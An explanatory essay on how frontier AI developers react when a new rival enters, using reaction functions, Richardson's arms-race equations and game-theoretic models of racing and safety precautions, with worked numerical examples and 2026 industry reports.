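# How AI developers react when a new rival enters: speed, safety and strategic complements

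## Reaction functions and strategic complements

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them because training such a model takes a great deal of money, computing power and skilled staff. Occasionally another company gathers these resources and starts building models at the same level. The existing developers may then speed up to avoid falling behind. They may also keep the same pace, perhaps because they were already going as fast as their chips and staff allowed, or slow down because the reward now looks smaller or harder to win.

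A newcomer adds more than its own work to the pace of AI development if established companies speed up in response, and less if they ease off. A faster pace leaves less time to check that one system is safe before the next arrives.

An *incumbent* is a company already developing AI at or near the frontier when a new company, the *entrant*, arrives. *Development speed* is how fast a company improves the capabilities of its models, not how often it releases products. A company can launch a product a month earlier without having learned to build a better one.

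Economists describe the incumbent's response with a *reaction function*, which gives a company's best choice for each choice its rivals might make. On a graph of the company's best speed against its rivals' speed, the line slopes up if a faster rival makes it worthwhile to go faster, and the speeds are then called *strategic complements*. If the line slopes down, they are *strategic substitutes*. If it is flat, the rivals' speed makes no difference. "Complements" here refers to the companies' choices, not to products that are used together, like printers and ink, so the speeds of two companies selling identical products can be strategic complements.

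### What decides the slope

*Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1983 working paper by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1985, supplied the standard test for strategic complements. Firms' actions are strategic complements if more aggressive play by one firm raises its competitors' marginal profit, the extra profit a company gets from doing a little more. They are strategic substitutes if more aggressive play lowers that marginal profit.

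The reasoning takes only a few steps. Write F for an incumbent's profit, x for its own speed and y for its rival's. The incumbent keeps adding speed until one more unit adds nothing to profit, so at its best choice the marginal profit F<sub>x</sub> is zero. Now the rival speeds up a little. That shifts the incumbent's marginal profit by F<sub>xy</sub>, the effect of y on F<sub>x</sub>, and the incumbent has to change x until marginal profit is back at zero. The slope of the reaction function is therefore

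slope = −F<sub>xy</sub> / F<sub>xx</sub>

where F<sub>xx</sub> is the effect of the incumbent's own speed on its marginal profit. At a maximum F<sub>xx</sub> is negative, because each further unit of speed is worth less than the one before. So the slope has the same sign as F<sub>xy</sub>. The lecture notes in Princeton's *Strategic Commitment in Two-Stage Games*, which give this derivation, add that the relation need not be symmetric: one company's speed can provoke a rival whose own speed makes the first company back off.

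Marginal and total profit are easily confused, and they can move in opposite directions. Suppose companies divide a market worth 100 in proportion to their speed, and an incumbent runs at speed 10. Against a rival at speed 5, the incumbent gets 66.7, and one more unit of speed would add 2.1. If the rival doubles its speed to 10, the incumbent gets only 50, but one more unit would now add 2.4, so it has a stronger incentive to speed up. If the rival then goes to speed 40, the incumbent gets 20 and one more unit would add only 1.6, so its incentive weakens.

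Bulow and colleagues showed that price competition and quantity competition can each produce either strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Textbooks usually teach price competition as the case of complements and quantity competition as the case of substitutes. In the price example in UC Davis' *Differentiated Products*, another set of course slides, two firms with equal costs both charge 12. When one firm's unit cost falls from 8 to 2, it cuts its price to 8.8 and the other firm cuts its own to 11.2. In the quantity example, each firm starts by making 1.33 units. When one firm's cost falls from 8 to 4, it expands to 2 units and the other cuts back to 1. But quantity competition produces complements when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a one percent price rise always loses the same percentage of sales. So knowing that AI companies compete on speed isn't enough to tell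 whether their choices are complements or substitutes. That depends on the shape of the payoffs, which is also why economists' models of patent races have found both.

The slope of a rival's reaction function affects what an incumbent should do even before the rival reacts. Suppose an incumbent can build a large data centre now, which would commit it to going faster later. If the rival's reaction function slopes down, the rival will slow down in response, so the incumbent gains by building more than it would have built for its own use. If the function slopes up, the rival will speed up, so the incumbent does better to build less. The Princeton notes call these two strategies the "top dog" and the "puppy dog", names taken from the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. According to Bulow and colleagues, earlier studies of entry had always stressed the use of excess capacity because they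 looked at the total profits of potential entrants and ignored the marginal profits of the firms already competing.

### A worked example

Take two incumbents that follow the same simple rule:

own speed = 10 + b × (sum of rivals' speeds)

The number b is the slope of the reaction function. With no entrant, each incumbent has one rival, and in equilibrium both choose the speed x that satisfies x = 10 + bx, which gives x = 10/(1 − b). When an entrant arrives with a fixed speed of 4, each incumbent responds to a total rival speed of x + 4, so x = 10 + b(x + 4).

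| Slope b | Each incumbent before | Each incumbent after | Total before | Total after | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 20 | 24 | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| 0 (no reaction) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| −0.5 (substitutes) | 6.67 | 5.33 | 13.33 | 14.67 | +1.33 |

With strategic complements, the entrant contributes 4 and the field gains 12. The extra 8 comes from the two incumbents, who respond in rounds. Each first adds 2, half of the entrant's 4. Each then adds 1 in response to the other's 2, then 0.5, and so on, for a total of 4 each.

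With strategic substitutes, the incumbents' adjustments alternate in direction. Each first slows by 2, then speeds up by 1 because the other has slowed too, then slows by 0.5, and so on, ending 1.33 slower than before. Together they slow by 2.67 while the entrant adds 4, so the field's total speed still rises by 1.33, a third of the entrant's own speed. The change in the total is 4(1 + b)/(1 − b), which is positive for any slope b between −1 and 1. It falls to zero only when b reaches −1, where each incumbent slows by a full unit for every unit its rivals add.

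*Aggregate comparative statics* (Acemoglu and Jensen, 2013) proves results of this kind for a much wider class of games, in which each player's payoff depends on its own action and on some total of everybody's actions. With strategic substitutes, entry lowers the combined action of the players already there. Entry raises the overall total if payoffs are smooth, each player has diminishing returns to its own action, and a further technical condition called local solvability holds. A game with strategic substitutes that also meets these three conditions behaves like the bottom row of the table. In other games this behavior is not guaranteed, because later rounds of adjustment can outweigh the first so much that a player with a new reason to do more ends up doing less.

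### When reactions feed on themselves

The rounds in the example shrink toward zero because each is half the size of the last. With a slope of 1, each incumbent would add 4 in every round, without end. With a slope above 1, each round would be bigger than the one before.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, worked out the mathematics of this for arms races. He began during the First World War, while serving in an ambulance unit. His model is a pair of equations for the armaments x and y of two nations:

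dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which each nation's armaments grow. In Florida State University's lecture notes, *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, k and l measure how strongly each nation arms in response to the other, α and β the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences, and g and h the grievances each side holds regardless of what the other has. Richardson (1951) left the nations unnamed in a letter to *Nature*, *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, because he took the motives to be common to mankind, though the constants might differ between nations.

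Armaments stop growing when the left-hand sides are zero. The first equation then becomes x = (k/α)y + g/α, which is a reaction function with slope k/α. In the worked example, k/α is b and g/α is 10. The two reaction lines cross at a single point unless they are parallel. The nations move towards that point if αβ is greater than kl, which means the two slopes multiply to less than 1, and away from it if αβ is less than kl. Two identical nations move towards it if the slope is less than 1. If the slope is greater than 1, fear has a stronger effect than fatigue, and both sides arm faster and faster.

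A slope below −1, which makes speeds steep substitutes, is also unstable, but it leads to a shake-out. With b = −1.5 in the rule and no entrant, two incumbents could in principle both stay at speed 4. If one moves up to 5, the other's best speed falls to 2.5. The first then responds with 6.25, and the second drops to about 0.6. Within another round or two, the second company has quit and the first is alone at 10.

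Florida State University's notes also reproduce Richardson's own test. He plotted the yearly increase in the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary against the level of spending. The total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the points fell close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. In the model, that slope is k − α, and a positive value means the race is unstable. The fit is striking, but it uses four points and assumes that the two alliances had the same constants.

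Richardson also considered a milder reaction, in which a nation responds only to the gap between its rival's armaments and its own. The slope then becomes K/(K + α), where K is the strength of the response to the gap. This is below 1 however large K is, so two companies that only want to keep level, and that find speed costly, cannot drive each other into a spiral. Richardson rejected this version as inadequate on its own because arms races do happen.

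When speeds are strategic complements, an entrant that reacts to its rivals can raise everyone's speed far more than one with a fixed speed. The entrant in the worked example had a fixed speed. If it instead follows the same rule as the other companies, with a slope of 0.4, two companies settle at 16.7 each and three settle at 50 each. At a slope of 0.5, two settle at 20 each and three never settle. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) makes the same point about nations: the equations for every pair among three countries can be stable while the three together are not.

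No company can accelerate forever, so an unstable result means that something outside the equations, such as the supply of chips or the patience of investors, determines where the race stops. Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A reaction function in economics instead assumes that each company picks its best reply, although Smith notes that later writers derived equations of the same type from calculated strategy.

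### Reactions, head counts and shared trends

Incumbents might speed up after an entrant arrives because their reaction functions slope up. They could also speed up because they face one more competitor, whatever its speed, or because a trend is speeding up every company.

In the worked example, an entrant matters only through its speed, so one with a speed of zero would change nothing. Real entry can also change the incumbents' reaction rule. The model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these two effects. Each AI company chooses what share of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stood to gain.

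Gan applied the marginal-profit test to this model. Near the point where all the companies go at the same speed, speeds are complements if the prize, divided by the value each company keeps whether or not it wins, exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of companies, and substitutes if the ratio is smaller. In Gan's main case there are three companies and the ratio is 3, exactly on the boundary, so the reaction function's slope is zero and a small change in one company's speed doesn't change the others' best choice. With the prize unchanged, the same formula makes speeds complements for two companies and substitutes for four. Yet the share of computing power that each company puts into capability research rises throughout, from 11 percent with two companies to 50 percent with three and 95 percent, the most the model allows, with four.

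The number of companies has a separate effect on speed. Gan assumes that at any given common speed, the total danger from the industry is the same however many companies there are. Each company counts only the risk that its own speed adds, so a fourth company cuts the part each one counts from a third of the danger to a quarter. It also gives each company one more rival to take the prize from. If every company instead brings a fixed amount of danger of its own, the pull of the prize is strongest with three companies and weaker with four, and research shares can fall as companies join. The percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that three companies would land on 50 percent. They do show that an incumbent can respond differently to a rival speeding up than to a new rival entering.

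Shared trends are harder to rule out because they can produce the same acceleration as a reaction to the entrant. In the worked example, if the slope is zero but cheaper chips raise the constant in everyone's rule from 10 to 12 in the year the entrant appears, each incumbent speeds up by 20 percent. With a slope of 0.5 and no change in chips, each incumbent went from 20 to 24, which is also 20 percent.

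Arms race researchers have struggled for decades to tell whether rivals are reacting to each other. Exponential growth in both sides' military spending fits Richardson's equations, but Smith points out that it fits equally well with pressures inside each country, such as a military-industrial complex, or with both countries responding to a third. Most surveys of the statistical work have found limited evidence of stable action-reaction equations for military spending. India and Pakistan looked like one of the better cases from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

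To measure the slope of incumbents' reaction functions, a researcher would need the entrant's speed to change for a reason that does not also affect the incumbents directly. The arrival of a new AI company rarely meets this condition, because the cheaper chips, published methods and eager investors that allow it to enter are also available to incumbents.

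## The view that incumbents speed up

People who think that a new AI company makes the others hurry often begin with how the leading companies were founded. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Demis Hassabis, recounts this history in a conversation with Mounk, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, met at a lecture on AI safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI in 2015 as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. Musk, who had been warning about AI since 2012, later started xAI. If incumbents respond to a new rival by speeding up, each of these founders added to the danger they were worried about.

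Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a discussion of that remark on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that OpenAI's founding meant two leading labs instead of one, which would be much harder to coordinate when the time comes to slow down. The participant added that OpenAI's papers on large language models showed other companies what to build and that they could make money from it. By attracting more entrants, the papers would raise the total pace even if no incumbent reacted.

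Another LessWrong post, *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab…*, applies the argument to Anthropic. In this argument, former colleagues become competitors, so both groups rush and neglect safety work relative to capabilities, while safety research elsewhere goes no faster. The post also lists reasons for doubt. Two half-sized labs may get less done than one whole lab. Competition may speed up routine engineering but slow the unplanned discoveries that lead to new methods. It may also end open publication sooner, which would slow everyone else. The two labs may also compete on safety, to attract staff or to prepare for regulation.

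Some people inside the companies describe the same pressure. Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. In remarks quoted in a second Fortune (2026) article, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. A company that believes this has a reason to hurry when a strong new rival enters, even if the rival's founders mean well.

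More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 for an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no lab can realistically slow down on its own.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the conditions under which the argument holds in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Competition gives companies a stronger incentive to develop faster if there is at least a moderate first-mover advantage, the extra reward for arriving before rivals. An early company might get scarce chips and researchers first, or win customers who then find it hard to switch. Even if the race has no end point, companies trying to stay ahead indefinitely have a reason to speed up, especially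 when the gaps between them are small and no leader has become entrenched. The three accepted that the first-mover advantage might not exist, since a later company can learn from the leader's research, and they presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

The most common reply is that the race would have happened anyway. Participants in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the labs would have cooperated without OpenAI, and one asked whether its language model GPT-3 was a different kind of escalation from DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo four years earlier. This reply concerns whether OpenAI's founders deserve the blame. Incumbents may still have sped up in response to OpenAI, even if another rival would have appeared in its place.

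Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI developers are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that many of them don't believe in the risks or are willing to accept them, so little would change if the safety-minded people withdrew. If he is right, some incumbents won't speed up when a rival enters, because a company that wants to go at full speed regardless of its rivals has a flat reaction function.

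Coxon and the petitioners provide good evidence of what people in the companies feel, but they can't tell us how fast Anthropic would have gone if OpenAI had not existed. Even Google's reaction to ChatGPT, the best-known example of an incumbent hurrying, doesn't settle how fast Google would have moved without it. The formal models can at least show under what conditions a new rival would make incumbents speed up.

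### Safety as a handicap

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman stated the argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A journal version followed in 2016.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

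A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Coxon says Anthropic trusts nobody else with the technology, which would give it a high e.

The number µ sets how much talent matters compared with skipping precautions. Precautions can change a team's score by at most 1. If µ is 10, a team usually gains little by skipping them. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them.

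If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues considered this lack of knowledge fairly realistic for AI research in 2013, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε gains if this lets it overtake its best rival, which happens when its capability is less than ε below that rival's. Its capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width µ, so the chance of this is ε/µ, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team, and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.

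The team loses in the cases where it would have won anyway. These have probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

This holds when µ is below en. If µ is higher, every team chooses complete safety.

At µ = e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 when there are two teams and s = 1/3 when there are three, so a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50 percent to 67 percent. Teams cut more corners because a team with one chance in three of building the AI has less to lose by making that AI dangerous than a team with one chance in two. The gain from cutting corners stays the same, since it doesn't depend on n.

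Entry can also have no effect until the number of teams passes a threshold. With µ = 3 and e = 1, every team chooses complete safety when there are three or fewer, but safety drops to 3/4 when a fourth enters.

In the same model, with two teams and µ = e = 1, one team might choose a safety level r of 1/2 or less. If the other chooses a level s that is at least as high, it wins with probability (1 + r − s)²/2, and its payoff is s times that probability. Its best choice is s = (1 + r)/3, which is its reaction function. The team gives up a third of a point of safety for every point its rival gives up, so cuts in safety are strategic complements.

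Armstrong and colleagues describe the route to equilibrium as a ratchet, with each team reducing its precautions a little in response to the others. Suppose two teams have a safety level of 1/2 and a third joins at the same level. If all three keep choosing their best reply to the others' last choice, their safety levels fall to 0.42, then 0.38, then 0.35, and continue towards 1/3.

### What the teams know about each other

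If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it can choose its precautions to fit. Its chance of winning is the chance that all the other teams are weaker, which is (x/µ)<sup>n−1</sup>. When it cuts its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) above its own, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting the gain equal to the loss, as before, gives

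es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x, which has the solution s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams take more care, because they are likely to win without cutting corners.

More teams can make the outcome safer in this case if µ is high enough. Take µ = 10 and e = 1, so that s = x/n. With two teams, the winner takes risks only if both have capability below 2, which happens 4 percent of the time. With three teams, the winner takes risks only if all three have capability below 3, which happens 2.7 percent of the time. The overall risk of disaster falls from 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent.

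The incumbents still take less care when the third team enters. A team with a capability of 2.5, for example, cuts its safety from 1 to 0.83. The risk falls only because the best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

If every team knows every capability, only the top two teams matter, with a capability gap of Δ between them. To overtake the leader, the second team has to set its safety Δ below the leader's level s, so its AI would work with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. The leader chooses that level of safety because any more care would tempt the second team to overtake. If Δ is bigger than e, the leader chooses complete safety.

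An entrant that ranks third or lower therefore changes nothing. Suppose the two incumbents have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with e = 1. The gap is 0.2, so the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. An entrant at 0.3 doesn't change that risk. An entrant at 0.55 shrinks the gap to 0.05 and raises the risk to 95 percent. An entrant at 0.95 becomes the new leader with a gap of 0.35, and the risk falls to 65 percent. On average, entry still raises the risk, because the expected gap between the top two shrinks as the number of teams grows.

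The formulas give these risks of disaster when e = 1:

| µ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 3 | 0% | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |

AI companies today probably fall somewhere between the last two columns, because they can test each other's released models but know much less about what their rivals have in development. If so, a new company's effect on the risk depends heavily on µ, which nobody has measured.

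### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a handicap without saying what it uses up. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), safety uses up scarce resources that firms could otherwise put into speed. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. More speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while more safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

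The main result is that when more firms share the same total resources, each one shifts towards speed, so the industry as a whole goes faster and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. A single firm with all the resources would have no rival to beat. Wioletta Dziuda said in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes".

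Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. According to Dziuda, this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

This can be rational, as a made-up example shows. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20. Otherwise the winner gets 10 and the other firms get nothing. Building AGI is then worth an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 to the winner, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that lets a rival build it gets an average of −0.4 × 20 = −8. Winning is better than losing by 6, so the firm tries to win.

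The harm from the catastrophe cancels out of that comparison. If it were 2,000 instead of 20, winning would still be better than losing by 6. This cancellation is the central argument of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which holds that a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so its size has no effect on when they choose to deploy. The argument's weak point is its assumption that somebody else would build an equally dangerous system anyway. A firm whose own haste adds to the danger has some reason to hold back. In the Armstrong model that reason is the loss of ε/n, and in Gan's it is the part of the shared risk that each company's own speed creates.

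Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model could explain why AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions to go faster. A firm that would like a slower race but would fall behind if it slowed down alone gains from a rule that binds everyone. This fits what happened in the summer of 2026, when Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development, and Axios reported that OpenAI had helped to shape the employees' petition.

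The assumption of a fixed pool of resources suits a spin-off like Anthropic, whose founders took their skills out of an existing lab. It suits xAI less well, because a new company with a rich founder can bring in money that would not otherwise have gone into AI. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more to spend always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms put some of the extra money into safety, but more dangerous if the number is above it.

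When Gan drops the fixed pool and lets each new company bring its own computing power, the race still gets faster. The period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field shrinks from about 28 months with two companies to 18 with three and just under 15 with four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent to 75 percent and then 81 percent. As with Gan's research shares, the direction is more informative than the exact values. A fifth company makes no difference, because the first four already put as much into research as the model allows.

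In Gan's other case, research shares can fall as companies join. Total risk still rose with every added company in the examples Gan calculated, which went up to five companies. Entry can therefore raise total risk even when each incumbent slows down.

### When a third rival calms the race

A year before the joint paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. It concluded that a race becomes dangerous when there is a second developer, and that further developers can make it less dangerous.

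In this model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful in the competition that follows, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses, so a more cautious developer can loosen its own to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk. All developers end up equally reckless, at a level that depends on the one that most wants to win. An entrant that wants to win more than any incumbent does could make them all more reckless.

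An entrant that is no keener to win than the others has a different effect. Suppose there are N developers, each of which would lose 1 in a catastrophe and gain π from winning. When they are level, a developer that slightly loosens its restrictions raises its chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. The gain shrinks because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more developers.

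But a developer that triggers a catastrophe loses 1 plus its expected prize, or 1 + π/N. This loss also shrinks as N grows, but only slightly if the prize is small. Together, the two effects mean that the safest level of restriction three developers can sustain is stricter than for two if the prize is smaller than the direct loss from a catastrophe (π < 1), and looser if it is larger (π > 1). For companies that took extinction seriously, π would presumably be well below 1. It could be above 1 for a company that dismissed the risk or saw a rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction.

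Polborn differs from Armstrong and colleagues mainly on who can cause the disaster. In the Armstrong model only the winner's AI can cause it, so a team that probably won't win has little to fear from its own carelessness, and has even less to fear as more teams enter. In Polborn's model any developer can cause it, including one that was going to lose. That seems closer to the present situation, in which several companies run powerful models at the same time. In both models, going from one developer to two makes things worse. They differ on the effect of the third and later developers, which is the kind of entry that frontier AI has now.

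### One choice, with resources already given

The Armstrong model has one equilibrium for two teams and another for three. In each, all teams choose their safety levels once and at the same time, so no team can react to a rival's entry. The steps from 0.42 to 0.38 to 0.35 only illustrate how teams might move from the first equilibrium to the second, and Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic process as a possible refinement. In Gan's model, each company also chooses once, picking a share of computing power that it keeps for the whole period.

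Real incumbents may not react to a new rival right away. A company that ordered its chips two years ahead may be unable to speed up. It could also wait to see whether the newcomer's model is any good or whether the newcomer runs into trouble. And it can try to influence what its rivals do next, which is why Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider firms that commit themselves to caution. These points don't disprove the conclusion that incumbents speed up, but the models describe where companies might end up after a rival enters, and we can learn little from them about how long that takes. This could be a serious gap if AI capabilities change a lot within a year.

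The fixed capabilities are a bigger limitation. A team in the Armstrong model can't hire researchers, buy chips or raise money, so the only way it can go faster is to be less careful. The model leaves out an incumbent that responds to a rival by raising another ten billion dollars and spending some of it on safety. The economists Tom Lee and Louis Wilde let firms choose their spending in a 1980 model of patent races, and found that each firm spends more when it has more rivals. But their model doesn't include the risk of a disaster, so it can't be used to predict what happens to safety.

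The Armstrong model also assumes that staying in the race costs nothing, so a team with almost no chance of winning never quits. In reality, training a frontier model is expensive enough that a company falling behind might well stop, so the Armstrong model can't show an entrant driving a competitor out.

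## The view that incumbents keep their pace

An incumbent can speed up in response to a new rival only if it isn't already working as fast as it can. Customers, investors and strong rivals gave frontier developers reasons to hurry before the latest entrant arrived. If those pressures already had them working at full speed, another rival can't make them go faster.

### A ceiling on speed

In the worked example with a slope of 0.5, an entrant with a speed of 4 raised the field's total from 40 to 52. If neither incumbent could go faster than its starting speed of 20, each would want to move to 22 when the entrant arrived, but both would stay at 20. The total would rise only by the entrant's own 4, to 44. With a ceiling of 22, both incumbents would speed up to 22 and the total would reach 48.

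The reaction function in this example slopes up until it reaches the ceiling, then stays flat. So someone can agree that a new rival makes speed more worthwhile and still expect the incumbents to keep their pace. The economists Fudenberg and Koh include a maximum speed in their model of a race, and a maximum is also why adding a fifth company changes nothing in Gan's model.

A company with a fixed number of chips can still speed up, though, by moving some of them from safety research or serving customers to developing its next model, as companies do in Gan's main case when rivals join. The ceiling argument is therefore strongest for a company with little left to shift.

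### Chips, power and people

A company that wants to train a bigger model needs chips, electricity to run them and people who know how to use them, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. Nobody can build a data centre in the weeks after a rival announces itself.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips do this work better. If chip factories and power grids determine this growth, an entrant can change who gets the chips but cannot soon change how many there are.

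Capabilities have also risen steadily. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. If each new rival made the incumbents much faster, that rise should have sped up as companies entered. The best score jumped in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 against a previous high of 169, but one model is weak evidence of a faster trend.

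Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The lab had automated some parts of its research, but humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The article also reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

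Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different explanation. In an interview that appeared on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026) described this as a sharp change from its earlier pace of releases in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*.

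Both accounts might be partly right. The four models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so four launches in five weeks don't necessarily mean four advances in capability. Google also had some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to emphasize it in an interview with the *Financial Times*. But "no significant acceleration" and "a major factor" are hard to reconcile fully, unless a lot changed in a few weeks.

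The October account fits the idea that inputs set the pace, but it is also evidence against a hard ceiling. Google beat its own trend by increasing its inputs, so it must have had room to go faster before. Google had been trailing at the time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Argon at 166 on Epoch AI's index, three points below the leaders and the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. If Kavukcuoglu is right, the ceiling rises as models improve. Incumbents would then speed up whether or not anyone entered, and an observer could easily mistake this for a reaction to the latest rival.

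### Entrants that incumbents ignore

In ordinary markets, incumbents often do very little about a new competitor. Robinson (1988), in *Marketing Mix Reactions to Entry*, examined whether incumbents changed their products, distribution, marketing spending or prices in response to 115 entrants into markets with only a few sellers. Over the first two years, incumbents most often changed none of these or only one, and they very rarely changed all four.

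"No reaction or a single one" includes incumbents who responded in one way, so it doesn't mean that most did nothing. *Incumbent Defense Strategies Against New Product Entry* (Gatignon, Robertson and Fein, 1995) gives another reason for caution. Robinson's entrants were start-up businesses, and incumbents may have held back because they couldn't tell whether these would succeed. In the data Bowman and Gatignon used, which also covered other kinds of entry, 60.2 percent of incumbents responded to a new product and about 40 percent didn't.

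Some of the other incumbents may only have reacted late. Kalra, Rajiv and Srinivasan (1998) call it a puzzle that incumbents generally react after a significant delay, even with price cuts, which are easy to make. If an AI company took two years to respond, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by 28 points in the meantime at the recent rate.

A study of small towns supports a narrower claim, that the first few competitors matter much more than later ones. *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1991) compared 202 isolated local markets for five types of business, including doctors, dentists, druggists and plumbers. It had no direct data on profit margins, so it inferred them from the market size needed to support each number of firms. Suppose one dentist needs 2,000 customers to stay in business. If prices stay the same when a second arrives, 4,000 should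 be enough for both. If two dentists need 6,000, each must be earning less per customer, most likely because they compete.

Almost all of the change in competition happened when the second and third firms entered a market. Once a market had three to five firms, another entrant made little difference. Prices in one of the industries fell when the second and third firms entered and then levelled off, although they stayed above the prices in a competitive city market.

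Frontier AI already has OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a new developer would be at least the fourth. I expect the comparison with dentists to be weak, because dentists divide up a town's patients and do not race to invent something that could make the other dentists obsolete. The Armstrong model gives a similar result for a different reason, because an entrant ranked below second changes nothing if every team knows the others' capabilities.

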